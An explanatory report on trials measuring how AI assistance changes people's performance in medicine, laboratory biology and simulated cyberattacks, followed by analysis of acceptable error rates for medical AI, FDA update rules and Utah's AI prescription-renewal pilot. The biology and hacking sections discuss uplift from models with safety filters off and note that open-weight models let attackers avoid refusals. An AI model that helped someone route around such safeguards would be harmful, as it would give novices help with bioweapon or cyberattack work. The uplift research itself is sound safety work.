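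## Trials of what people achieve with AI help

GPT-6.2 Astra worked through Zero Energy on its own, but a patient who asks a chatbot about a headache has to describe the symptoms, understand the reply and decide what to do. If the patient leaves out an important symptom or ignores good advice, the model's knowledge doesn't help. People can also do better with a model than it does alone, by noticing its mistakes or supplying a skill it lacks.

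Researchers can use a randomised trial to measure how an AI system affects people's performance. They randomly assign some people to do a set of tasks with the system and others to do the same tasks without it. In a large enough trial the groups will be much alike, so a difference in results probably comes from the AI system. The researchers choose one main outcome in advance, the primary endpoint, because anyone who compares twenty outcomes will probably find a difference in at least one by luck. They report the effect with a confidence interval, the range of effect sizes that fit the data reasonably well. If that range includes zero, the trial has neither shown that the AI system helps nor ruled it out.

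### Members of the public judging symptoms

Bean, Payne and colleagues, in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), asked 1,298 people in the UK to imagine that they were ill, using ten scenarios such as a student with a sudden, very severe headache. Participants chose one of five courses of action, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they had in mind. Three doctors had agreed on the right course of action for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions. Some participants used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while a comparison group used whatever they normally would at home, mostly internet search or their own knowledge.

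| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, given the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the same models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

The comparison group chose the right course of action about as often as the people with AI help, and did better at naming conditions. Their odds of naming a relevant one were 1.76 times as high, with a confidence interval of 1.45 to 2.13. (Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. If a third of the AI users succeeded, odds 1.76 times as high would mean that about 47% of the comparison group did.)

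Much of the models' knowledge was missing from their conversations with users. The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66 to 73% of conversations, depending on the model. Bean and colleagues read 30 transcripts and found that 16 users had given only part of the necessary information in their first message, and only seven of those added more later. Wording also strongly affected the models' answers. When two users described nearly the same symptoms of bleeding around the brain, one got advice to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

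Performance fell further when users chose among the models' suggestions. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, and 34% of these were correct. In users' final answers, 39% of the conditions were correct, so users chose hardly better than at random.

The participants received £2.25 each and were not in pain or afraid, so they may have taken less care than people who are really ill. They might also have known their own symptoms better than an imaginary patient's. But the comparison group was also pretending to be ill, so neither difference easily explains why AI users named fewer relevant conditions than that group did. The models date from 2024, however, and Bean and colleagues leave open whether newer ones would close the gap or only score higher when tested alone.

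### A second opinion for clinicians in Kenya

A trained clinician should be better than a patient at judging a model's advice. Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, built a tool called AI Consult that reads a clinician's notes during a visit and shows a green, yellow or red signal. A yellow signal comes with advice that the clinician can ignore, and a red signal comes with a warning that the clinician must read before continuing. Most of Penda's clinicians are clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year internship.

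*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) compared clinicians with and without AI Consult, a decision support tool, across 39,849 patient visits. Independent physicians who reviewed the notes found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the AI group. The tool prevented about one diagnostic error in every 18 visits. These figures imply that reviewers found diagnostic errors in roughly 35% of visits without AI Consult and 29% with it, so most diagnostic errors remained.

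The study is limited evidence that the tool improves health. Employees of Penda and OpenAI, whose GPT-4o ran the tool, wrote the study. The reviewers saw only the notes, so care could look better than it was if the tool prompted clinicians to write fuller ones. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% of the others said they did not feel better, a difference that could be due to chance. The effect on errors grew after Penda began actively encouraging clinicians to use the tool, so a clinic that only installed it might see less benefit.

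A mostly different research team then tested AI Consult in a randomised trial, the strongest evidence published in 2026 on a language model in the care of real patients. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026), Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool and enrolled 9,691 patients. The primary endpoint was treatment failure within 14 days, judged by experts.

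Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the comparison group. After adjusting for the clinic and the clinician, Agweyu and colleagues estimated that the tool multiplied the odds of failure by 0.77, with an interval of 0.55 to 1.08. The adjustment probably reverses the direction of the difference because the groups were spread unevenly across clinics. One clinic had 1,088 patients in the AI group and 401 in the comparison group, while another had 90 and 585. Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) reports the adjusted estimate as a 23% decrease in treatment failures, but the interval also allows for a small increase.

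The tool improved the notes. The odds that reviewers judged a diagnosis or treatment plan appropriate were 1.7 times as high in the AI group. But Agweyu and colleagues found no clear improvement in the use of antibiotics or malaria drugs, or in the treatment of high blood pressure.

Clinicians often disregard good advice. Experts reviewed 1,000 red warnings and rated 92% of them as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4% as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in only 20% of those cases and partly in another 57%. The experts judged the clinician's decision on whether to follow the advice justified in only 28%. A better model would not fix this unless clinicians also had a reason to trust it more.

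The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* cautions that the findings may not apply in richer countries, where care is already better.

### A trial with a newer model

The Kenyan trial still used GPT-4o. Google tested a more recent model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, between November 2025 and May 2026. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (Tan, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, which gave people in the US a chatbot to help them prepare for a doctor's appointment. One group's chatbot had detailed instructions to gather background, explain what to expect and suggest questions. The comparison group used the same model with minimal instructions.

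In surveys after the conversations, 73.8% of those with the detailed version felt prepared, against 57.0% of the comparison group. Clinicians also rated its help as comprehensive more often (67.2% against 50.6%). The instructions alone raised both measures by about 17 percentage points, and testing the bare model would not have shown this effect.

The study can't show whether preparing with AI is better than preparing without it, because both groups used AI. Surveys came back for only 460 of the 866 conversations, and follow-up surveys two weeks later for only 95. People who feel prepared are also not necessarily healthier.

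### Novices in a biology laboratory

In biology, people worry that AI could help an untrained person make something dangerous. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks, participants worked alone on five tasks that together model how scientists make a virus from a known genetic sequence. Half could use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the safety filters off. The other half could use the internet but not AI.

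The primary endpoint was completing all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, but its uncertainty interval is wide, from 0.24 to 2.62, because so few people succeeded.

In *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, Active Site, which ran the trial, takes this as some reassurance that there was no large effect. The primary endpoint gives less reassurance than that suggests. Experts had forecast success rates of 27% with AI and 12% without. Both forecasts were clearly too high, but their ratio, 2.25, is still inside the interval, so the trial does not rule out the relative advantage the experts expected. Even if AI had doubled the odds of success, a trial with so few successes would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it.

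Hong and colleagues therefore combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with an interval of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing the low success rates, so it deserves less weight than one planned in advance. A larger share of the AI group also reached 21 of the 22 tracked steps, which is another sign of modest help.

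The participants' experiences suggest why AI helped only modestly. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource, perhaps because videos show hand movements that text cannot. The models also gave wrong information on one of the harder tasks, which novices would have struggled to notice. People who used AI more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells, the only task with enough successes to test for this relationship.

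### Why written plans improve more than laboratory results

AISI reported a much larger effect on writing in its trends report. Non-experts who used frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory protocol for recovering a virus, compared with those who had only the internet. The interval was 2.8 to 7.9, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

This is compatible with the laboratory result. An odds ratio of 4.7 means less than a 4.7-fold increase in successes, and the size of the increase depends on how many people succeed without AI. It would raise a 10% success rate to 34% and a 50% success rate to 82%.

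Laboratory work also requires skills that a good plan does not supply. Suppose that half of the people without AI can find or write an adequate plan, and that AI raises this to 82%. If only one in ten people with an adequate plan can carry it out in eight weeks, 5% of the comparison group and about 8% of the AI group would succeed. In groups of 77, that is roughly four people against six, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. AI would have multiplied the laboratory success rate by about 1.6, which is well inside the interval that Hong and colleagues estimated.

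A third experiment, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), fits this pattern. It tested novices on biology questions and coding problems that people answer at a computer. AI raised their accuracy from about 5% to 17%, a factor of about 3.4. The paper describes this as "4.16× more accurate", but that figure is an odds ratio.

The gap between writing and doing may be narrower than Hong and colleagues found. AISI reports that novices in its internal studies succeeded at hard laboratory tasks with AI, and that those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. This correlation doesn't show that the model was responsible, because more determined people may both use it more and succeed more often.

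### Hacking with AI help

AISI also commissioned a trial of how much AI helps people carry out cyberattacks. In *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) gave 157 people three simulated attacks to attempt, and half the participants had AI tools. On the easiest attack, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and by 5 points for people with technical backgrounds. Hardly anyone finished the harder attacks, with or without AI, and most of the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

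AI helped novices most with the first questions in each attack. If it mainly helps people get started, it may increase the number of people who attempt attacks more than the number who can finish a difficult one.

The model refused at least one request from half of the participants who had AI. The result therefore applies to models with their safeguards on, whereas novices in the biology trial used models without safety filters. An attacker with an open-weight model could avoid most refusals.

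### Results that arrive after the models have moved on

Academic papers often test outdated models, and trials with people are especially exposed to this because they take so long.

| Trial | Main models | People took part | Results published | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bean and colleagues | GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ | August–October 2024 | February 2026 | 16 months |
| Agweyu and colleagues | GPT-4o | April–July 2025 | Summer 2026 | About a year |
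| Hong and colleagues | Frontier models of mid-2025 | June–August 2025 | February 2026 | 6 months |
| Aguirre and colleagues | o3, GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and others | September 2025–January 2026 | May 2026 | 4 months |
| Tan and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Flash | November 2025–May 2026 | October 2026 | 5 months |

The gap excludes the time people spent taking part in the trial and the time needed to plan it. PATH (2025), the health organisation that sponsored the Kenyan trial, announced it in March 2025. When the results came out, GPT-4o was two years old. GPT-5 appeared about two weeks before the biology trial ended, too late for most participants to use it much.

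The delay in publishing the hacking trial was long enough to matter, because at AISI's doubling time of 4.7 months, the length of task that models can manage would have grown about 3.5-fold between the trial's start and its publication. In April 2026, a month before the results appeared, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview had finished a 32-step attack with no human help. The tasks were different, so this doesn't contradict the trial's finding that most people could not finish a hard attack with AI. But defenders who read that finding in May were reading about models much weaker than the latest ones.

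Journal review causes part of the delay, which researchers can avoid by posting results before review, as Hong and colleagues did. The wait for rare outcomes is harder to shorten. A co-author of the Kenyan trial told Michigan Public that detecting a meaningful difference in treatment failures would take about 139,000 people. Enrolling that many at the trial's rate would take more than three years.

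### Repeating the trials

Some trials would be cheap to repeat. Bean and colleagues collected their data in under eight weeks, and paying their 1,298 participants cost less than £3,000 at the stated rate. A health service could keep a similar trial running and add each important new model as another group. If it also kept one old model and the group without AI for comparison, it could tell an improvement in the models from a change in the participants. It would need to keep the scenarios private so that developers could not train models on them.

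With 600 answers per group, as in the Oxford trial, the difference between two models would have a margin of error of about 5.6 percentage points. A trial of that size would show whether a new model brought users close to what the models achieved alone, but not whether a rare, dangerous mistake had become rarer.

Penda could also compare models in its clinics, because Korom and colleagues designed AI Consult so that another model could replace GPT-4o. They chose GPT-4o partly for its speed, since clinicians need advice before they tell the patient what happens next. A trial of the strongest model might therefore provide little evidence about the one a busy clinic would use.

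Nobody could repeat an eight-week laboratory trial for every new model. A smaller trial would be more informative if it tracked how far each person gets, since partial progress is evidence even when hardly anyone finishes. Aguirre and colleagues recommend concentrating on the bottlenecks in an attack, where a little help could quickly lead to more successful attacks. They also want researchers to agree on standard measures of uplift. Two trials a year apart can show a trend only if they use the same tasks and measures.

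### Cheaper substitutes

Studies with simulated patients can be finished while the models they test are still new. *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026) describes a test with 150 invented cases in Polish. The researchers ran the consultations with Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and two other models in two days in August 2026, and published the paper the following month.

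Such tests are useful only if they predict how well real people do. Bean and colleagues checked this by having a language model play the patient in their own scenarios. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 61% of the time, far more often than the human users. Their success in a scenario was only weakly related to how well people chose what to do, and unrelated to how well people named conditions. Exam questions on the same conditions predicted people's results no better. In several cases a model scored above 80% on the questions while its users scored below 20%.

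A newer language model might imitate confused or forgetful patients more convincingly, but researchers would have to show this by testing models with simulated and human patients side by side. If the simulation several times ranked models in the same order as the trials with human patients, researchers could use it between trials and check it again whenever models or users changed noticeably.

AI can also replace the expert reviewers, which saves time while keeping real patients in the trial. In the first Penda study, AI Consult reduced treatment errors by 22% according to GPT-4.1's ratings and by 13% according to physicians' ratings. For diagnostic errors, the reductions were 19% and 16%. Both sets of ratings showed that the tool helped, but GPT-4.1's ratings overstated the benefit by different amounts for the two types of error, so no single correction would have worked for both.

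## The error rate accepted in medicine

Whether a medical system is good enough to use depends on the kinds of errors it makes as well as the number, because missing an illness and raising a false alarm do different amounts of harm. Suppose 1,000 patients are tested and 50 of them are ill. Clinicians with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 80% miss 5 of the ill patients and raise 190 false alarms among the 950 healthy ones. An AI system with a sensitivity of 94% and a specificity of 70% misses 3 and raises 285 false alarms.

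The system misses two fewer ill people but raises 95 more false alarms, so it is better only if one miss does more harm than 47.5 false alarms. That is easy to accept if a miss means an untreated heart attack and a false alarm means a blood test, but much harder if each false alarm leads to surgery.

The break-even number of false alarms per miss is

w = (1 − p)(Sp_c − Sp_s) / (p(Se_s − Se_c))

Here p is the share of patients who are ill, Se is sensitivity, Sp is specificity, and c and s stand for the clinicians and the system. If 20% of patients are ill instead of 5%, the break-even number falls to 10. If only 0.5% are ill, it rises to almost 500. The same system can therefore be worth using in a specialist clinic but do more harm than good in screening the general public, even if its sensitivity and specificity are the same in both places.

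### How a new version changes the verdict

Suppose a hospital decides that one miss is as bad as 30 false alarms. It can then add up the harm from each option, counting a false alarm as 1 and a miss as 30.

| | Sensitivity | Specificity | Misses | False alarms | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 90% | 80% | 5 | 190 | 340 |
| Version 1 | 94% | 70% | 3 | 285 | 375 |
| Version 2 | 94% | 76% | 3 | 228 | 318 |
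| Version 3 | 96% | 82% | 2 | 171 | 231 |
| Version 4 | 98% | 72% | 1 | 266 | 296 |

Version 1 does more harm than the clinicians. Version 2 does less harm than they do, although it finds no more ill people than version 1. Version 3 misses fewer ill people and raises fewer false alarms than the clinicians, so the hospital no longer needs to agree on how bad a miss is to compare them.

Version 4 misses the fewest people and still does less harm than the clinicians. But a hospital that already uses version 3 should switch only if it thinks one miss is worse than 95 false alarms. Hospitals would overlook this if they compared each new version only with the clinicians.

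Version 4 might not even be a technical advance. Many diagnostic systems give each patient a score, and the developer chooses the cut-off above which the system raises an alarm. Lowering the cut-off catches more ill people and alarms more healthy ones, with no change to the underlying model. A rising sensitivity is a sign of progress only if specificity has not fallen to pay for it. (With only 50 ill patients, the difference between 3 misses and 5 could also be luck.)

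### What staff, doctors and the public say they would accept

Several research teams have asked the people affected how many errors are tolerable. *Should artificial intelligence have lower acceptable error rates than humans?* (Lenskjold, Nybing and colleagues, 2023) describes a Copenhagen hospital that introduced an AI system to diagnose knee osteoarthritis from X-rays. The system misdiagnosed its first patient, and the team realised that nobody had decided how often it was allowed to fail.

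Staff of the radiology department, including secretaries as well as radiologists, answered the question at a morning conference in February 2022. They first gave the error rate they would accept from human readers of these X-rays, then the rate they would accept from an AI model. The 44 people in the analysis accepted an average error rate of 11.3% from humans and 6.8% from AI.

Lenskjold and colleagues left out a 45th person, who would have accepted an error rate of 30% from humans and 80% from AI. Including that person changes the averages to 11.7% for humans and 8.4% for AI, which narrows the gap from 4.5 percentage points to 3.3. Everyone answered the question about humans first, which may have affected their answer about AI.

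Earlier research had found that human readers disagreed with experts on 10 to 14% of such X-rays, and that this AI system had an error rate of 13%. The limit the staff set for AI would therefore have ruled out the human readers too.

Unlike the Copenhagen question, *Acceptable accuracy for medical AI*, a paper by Arvidsson and colleagues in BMJ Health & Care Informatics, treated misses and false alarms separately. In spring 2025, the researchers mailed a questionnaire to random samples of 500 physicians and 500 other adults in Sweden, and 45% of the physicians and 31% of the public replied. It described three situations (deciding which patients with chest pain need urgent care, deciding which patients with sore throats do, and detecting heart attacks on an electrocardiogram) and stated how well people currently do in each. Respondents then gave the largest number of cases that an AI system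 should be allowed to miss or refer unnecessarily.

For chest pain, the answers were as follows.

| | True emergencies referred, out of 100 | Other patients referred unnecessarily, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Nurse, as described | 84 | 66 |
| Physicians' standard for AI | At least 95 | At most 50 |
| Public's standard for AI | 100 | At most 50 |

Arvidsson and colleagues found a similar pattern in the other two situations. Both groups wanted AI to miss fewer emergencies and raise fewer false alarms than the nurse, so they never had to say how many false alarms they would accept to avoid one miss. Some systems that are clearly better than the nurse would fail their standards. For example, a system that referred 92 of the emergencies and 55 of the others would fail both groups' tests, even though it would miss half as many emergencies as the nurse and send 11 fewer people to hospital unnecessarily.

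The public's standard of 100% is also impossible to verify, because no finite number of cases can show that a system never misses. A developer could meet it trivially by building a system that calls everyone sick. Arvidsson points out in the University of Gothenburg's *AI must outperform physicians* that such a system will never miss a serious disease, but is useless.

Dermatologists in Australia wanted a higher standard for some uses of AI than for others. *Attitudes Towards the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology* (Partridge, Janda and colleagues, 2025) reports a 2024 survey completed by 122 dermatologists, 16% of those invited. Of these, 52% wanted a system that helps a dermatologist make a diagnosis to have an error rate at least as low as the best dermatologist's, while 38% wanted this for a system that non-specialists use to screen for melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer.

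The lower standard for screening makes sense if a dermatologist examines whatever the system flags, but less sense for the lesions it clears, which might never be examined again. A standard of "as good as the best" would exclude nearly every practising dermatologist.

In an earlier Australian survey, answered in 2019, 63% of 97 dermatologists wanted AI that supports diagnosis to perform at least as well as the best dermatologists. The figure in the newer survey is 52%, or 56% without the eight people who skipped the question. With samples this small, the fall could easily be chance. It might also mean that doctors relax their standards as they get used to AI, because the share who had used it clinically rose from 14% to 43% between the surveys.

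*Stakeholder perspectives towards diagnostic artificial intelligence*, a review of qualitative research, found similar disagreement about the minimum acceptable accuracy. Some people in the studies it covers expected AI to work "flawlessly". Respondents can demand perfection in a questionnaire without facing the consequences of that standard, such as a longer wait in an emergency department.

### Should AI meet a stricter standard than clinicians?

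One reason to say yes is that AI errors can spread further. A faulty version of an AI system makes the same mistake in every hospital that uses it, whereas a clinician's bad habit affects only their own patients. Lenskjold and colleagues add that approved systems are usually "locked", so they give the same result for the same X-ray on day 100 as on day one. A new colleague would learn from a correction in that time.

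Equal error rates also don't guarantee equal safety. Hospitals design their checks to catch the mistakes that people tend to make, such as overlooking something at the end of a long shift. An AI system doesn't get tired, but it may misread an X-ray that any radiologist would read correctly, and the staff who rely on that reading may not think to check for such a mistake.

The measured error rate is also uncertain. Suppose a system's measured sensitivity is 94%, but its true sensitivity in a particular hospital could be as low as 88%. If clinicians there achieve 90%, the hospital might reasonably require a higher measured score to be confident that the system is no worse than they are. The margin it requires above 90% should shrink as it collects more cases.

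However, a strict standard harms patients while they wait for a system that meets it. Suppose a service sees 1,000 true chest-pain emergencies a year. The nurse in the Swedish survey would miss 160 of them, and a system with 92% sensitivity would miss 80. If the service rejects the system because its sensitivity is below 95%, it will miss 80 more emergencies a year than it would have with the system, provided the system performs as well in practice as in tests.

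Without AI, patients may also face a long wait or get no care at all, rather than see a careful clinician. Lenskjold and colleagues expect a shortage of radiologists, and ask whether a slightly less accurate system would be acceptable if it took over simple X-rays and freed radiologists for harder ones. That depends on how much patients with harder cases would benefit, which an error rate for knee X-rays doesn't measure.

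What counts as an error isn't always clear, either. Experts sometimes reach different conclusions from the same knee X-ray, and they still debate whether the diagnostic criteria match the patient's condition. If human readers differ from experts in at least 10% of cases, a 6.8% error limit may partly measure how closely a system imitates one group of experts.

The arguments for strictness are good reasons to demand more evidence and closer supervision for a new system, and a hospital can relax both requirements later. They are weaker reasons to set a permanently lower error limit for AI than for clinicians, because the hospital would then keep rejecting systems that long experience had shown to be safer than the clinicians.

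### How supervision moves the threshold

If a system errs in 5% of cases and a reviewer catches 80% of the errors, 1% of patients receive a wrong answer. Without the reviewer, the system would need an error rate of 1% to match that. The acceptable error rate for a supervised system can therefore be five times as high, but only if the reviewer catches 80% of the errors in practice.

Wu, Nagori and Kamaleswaran (2026), in *Deployment protocol and base model jointly determine residual risk*, tested how well fixed rules can do part of this checking. Their program checks each answer from a language model, for example for whether required information is missing or the model has exceeded its authority. If an answer breaks a rule, the program sends it back to the model for repair. If that fails, the program withholds the answer and passes the case to a clinician. In a second arrangement, no clinician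 is available and the faulty answer reaches the user.

When clinicians were available, no more than 6% of the answers that reached users broke a rule, whichever of the five models was used. Without clinicians, the figure ranged from 0% to 50%, depending on the model. The stronger models also needed much less help from clinicians. The program delivered over 99% of the answers from Claude Sonnet 4.5 but fewer than half of those from Qwen 7B, a small open-weight model. In a hospital with 1,000 requests a day, clinicians might have to handle fewer than 10 cases with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and more than 500 with Qwen 7B.

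An answer could obey the rules and still be medically unsound. In a larger test, Wu and colleagues ran Llama 3.1 70B on scenarios from three hospitals, and none of the answers that reached users broke a rule. An emergency physician then reviewed 50 of the outputs. Of the 30 that the program had allowed, 5 were potentially harmful, including 2 that the physician rated as catastrophic. All 5 contained errors of clinical reasoning that the rules could not detect, such as misreading a laboratory result.

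With so few cases, the true share of harmful answers could be from 7% to 34%, and another physician might have judged some of them differently. Even 7% is far above the zero the automatic check recorded. A smaller Llama model broke no rules in the answers it delivered on the hardest HealthBench conversations, yet it earned at most 7% of the available points. A hospital that relaxes its threshold because a system is supervised needs to measure the harm that remains after supervision.

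The physician reviewed the 20 outputs that the program had blocked or passed on and rated none of them as harmful. But all 20 lacked critical information, because the program replaces a withheld answer with advice to consult a clinician. This advice protects the patient only if a clinician is available soon enough.

Human supervisors miss errors too, especially when they trust the system. Tajima (2026), in *Theoretical Exploration of Error Thresholds for Clinical AI Decision Support in Nursing*, built a simulation around the equation

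Error = R × (1 − A)

where A is the system's accuracy and R is the share of its recommendations that the nurse follows. In this model, nurses follow AI more often when they have little experience, when the task is complex and when the system is more accurate. For a novice with a complex task, the coefficients work out at R = 0.671 + 0.301A. If A is 0.7, the novice follows 88% of the recommendations and errs in 26% of cases.

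The system needs an accuracy of at least 0.78 to bring the novice's errors below 20%, and 0.89 to bring them below 10%. At 0.89, the novice follows 94% of the advice. People check a better system less, which cancels some of its benefit. The same equations give a threshold of about 0.81 for a nurse with ten years' experience and a simple task. A hospital might therefore let experienced staff use a system before new staff do.

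These thresholds only illustrate the method. Tajima calculated the effect of accuracy from three experiments in which members of the public predicted the outcomes of speed dates with AI help. The effects of experience and complexity were chosen based on theory. The equation also treats nurses as always right when they ignore the system. If a novice were right only 70% of the time when ignoring it, the error rate at an accuracy of 0.89 would be about 12% instead of 10%.

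Real clinicians may also behave differently. In the Kenyan trial, clinicians fully followed only 20% of the red warnings that experts reviewed. Those warnings were about problems with decisions the clinicians had already made, so they were probably easier to ignore than suggestions given before a decision. A hospital would have to measure how much its own staff rely on the AI before setting a threshold this way.

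### How the FDA handles new versions

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews medical devices, including many AI systems, before they go on sale. A manufacturer normally needs a further review before changing a device in a way that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. This requirement gives patients some protection against a worse version, but it also discourages manufacturers from releasing a better one.

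Since December 2022, US law has allowed manufacturers to ask the FDA to approve a predetermined change control plan together with the device. Under FDA guidance from December 2024, the plan should list the changes the manufacturer intends to make, such as retraining the system on images from a new type of scanner. For each change, it should state which data the manufacturer will use, how it will test the new version and what results that version must achieve. The plan should also assess the benefits and risks of the changes, separately and together. If a new version meets the criteria, the manufacturer can release it without another application.

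Suppose a plan requires a sensitivity of at least 94% and a specificity of at least 80%. In the earlier table, version 3 would pass. Version 4 misses the fewest people, but it would fail because its specificity is 72%. The manufacturer would then have to apply to the FDA to sell version 4.

If each version were allowed to be one percentage point less sensitive than the one before, five updates could reduce sensitivity by five points without any of them failing. The guidance therefore asks manufacturers to compare a changed device with the version that has none of the changes. A plan also has to deal with the risk that, when many versions are tested, one passes by luck.

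Change plans suit systems with one narrow task. A manufacturer can describe in advance what retraining on new images should improve and what it might make worse. It would struggle to do the same when replacing one general-purpose language model with another, because nobody can predict everything the new model will do differently.

Performance can also fall when the software stays the same. A hospital may buy a different scanner or treat a different mix of patients, or its staff may start using the system in unexpected ways. In September 2025 the FDA asked for public comments on how to measure the performance of AI devices in ordinary use, including what should trigger a new evaluation. The request imposed no new duties on manufacturers.

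Misses are particularly hard to monitor. A follow-up test usually reveals a false alarm quickly, but a missed patient goes home. The hospital finds out only if that patient comes back or someone checks a sample of the people the system cleared.

Even a complete record takes time to show a decline. Suppose a hospital tests 1,000 people a month, of whom 50 are ill, and the system's sensitivity falls from 94% to 88%. The expected number of misses rises from three a month to six, but a system still at 94% would miss six or more people in about 8% of months by chance. After ten months, the expected total would be 60 misses instead of 30. That difference is too large to attribute to chance, but by then the system would have missed about 30 more ill people than it would have at 94%.

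### Utah's automated prescription renewals

In January 2026, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) made a 12-month agreement with Doctronic, a company whose AI system renews prescriptions. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) explains that state and federal laws technically don't allow AI programs to do this. Utah waived its own requirements, and the FDA signalled that it did not plan to intervene.

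A patient names the medicine to renew, and the system checks the earlier prescription and asks about side effects and changes in health. It can renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it can't start a treatment or change a dose. It covers about 190 medicines, excluding controlled substances, injections and drugs that require routine laboratory tests.

The review rule has three phases. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* requires a licensed clinician to authorise every request in Phase 1. Doctronic will check 10% of cases in Phase 2 and a random sample in Phase 3, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. The pilot was still in Phase 1 in October 2026, when Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026) reported that a doctor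 had to approve every renewal before it reached a pharmacy.

Published accounts agree that a threshold of 250 helps determine when full review ends, but they disagree about what the 250 refers to. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* and Medical Economics (2026) report that doctors review the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine. HLTH (2026) gives the threshold as 250 refills in total. The Freeman Spogli Institute's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* describes immediate review for the first 250 patients and later review for the next 1,000.

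If doctors found no serious error in 250 renewals of one class of medicine, the true rate for that class could still be as high as 1.2%. If the 250 renewals were spread over all the medicines, with only one or two for each on average, the 1.2% limit would apply only to the overall rate. Doctors would have learned almost nothing about the error rate for blood thinners, for example.

The latest published results cover the first five months. The system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. It passed the other 28% to a doctor, which the doctors considered appropriate in 69% of those cases and too cautious in 31%. The rates per 1,000 requests are as follows.

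| | Doctor would renew | Doctor saw a need for more information or review |
|---|---|---|
| System recommended renewal | 655 | 65 |
| System passed the case to a doctor | 87 | 193 |

If the reviewing doctors were right, 258 of the 1,000 requests needed a closer look, and the system recognised 193 of them. That is a sensitivity of 75%, which sounds much worse than 91% agreement. (It also passed on 87 requests unnecessarily, which gives a specificity of 88%.)

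Doctronic had a second doctor look at the renewals that the first had questioned. For 97% of the renewals the system recommended, at least one of the two doctors considered renewal appropriate. Counting only the cases that both doctors questioned reduces the 65 missed cases to about 22 and raises the sensitivity to 90%. But the second opinions could only improve the system's score, because they covered only the cases in which the first doctor had disagreed with it. A second doctor would probably also have questioned some of the 655 renewals that the first approved.

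A request for more information doesn't mean the renewal would have hurt anyone. After about three months, the Utah office had received no reports of serious safety incidents. Analyses that Doctronic sent to the office rated each disagreement between "no risk" and "minor-to-moderate risk". However, the doctors in these results worked for Doctronic, and the sample was small. The office has since started an independent review.

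Doctronic had earlier told Utah that its system matched doctors' treatment plans in 99.2% of 500 urgent-care cases, as Becker's Hospital Review reported. The renewal figure of 91% comes from a different task and perhaps a different definition of agreement, so it doesn't show that the system became worse. A regulator therefore needs results from the exact use it is about to allow.

Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals where it was too cautious. This could reduce the 87 unnecessary referrals but could also increase the 65 cases in which the system should have asked for more. Doctors would need to review decisions from the tuned version to measure either effect.

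### Which standard Utah applied

Some critics wanted the AI system to have access to each patient's full medical record before renewing a prescription. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (May 2026) compared this demand with ordinary practice. Pharmacists in Utah can give emergency refills from dispensing records alone, and telehealth doctors often renew prescriptions for patients whose earlier records they can't see. Requiring full records would therefore hold the AI system to a standard that several existing services don't meet.

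The memo also gives good reasons to doubt this comparison. A pharmacist talks to the patient and may remember them, while an emergency doctor can examine them. The pilot also deals with long-term illness, where missing laboratory results and recent notes matter most. The office chose a compromise, under which Doctronic recommends that patients share their records or book a free video appointment, and notes the reason if they decline.

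It also proposed rules that depend on the danger of the drug. It recommended taking flecainide, which treats irregular heart rhythms, off the list. Before renewing certain blood thinners, the system would have to ask about bleeding, recent surgery and other medicines, and refer the case to a doctor if any answer was yes. This is a sensible way to weigh misses against false alarms, because with these drugs a missed warning sign does far more harm than an unnecessary call to a doctor.

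The memo also covered accountability. Doctronic's terms of service disclaimed liability for medical malpractice and capped damages at $200 or six months' fees, whichever was greater. The office proposed to remove the malpractice waiver and lift the cap for harm from renewals in the pilot.

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained in April that it had learned of the agreement only afterwards, and called for the pilot to be suspended immediately. The state continued the pilot but set up a working group with the board. It also dropped two drugs from the list, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026).

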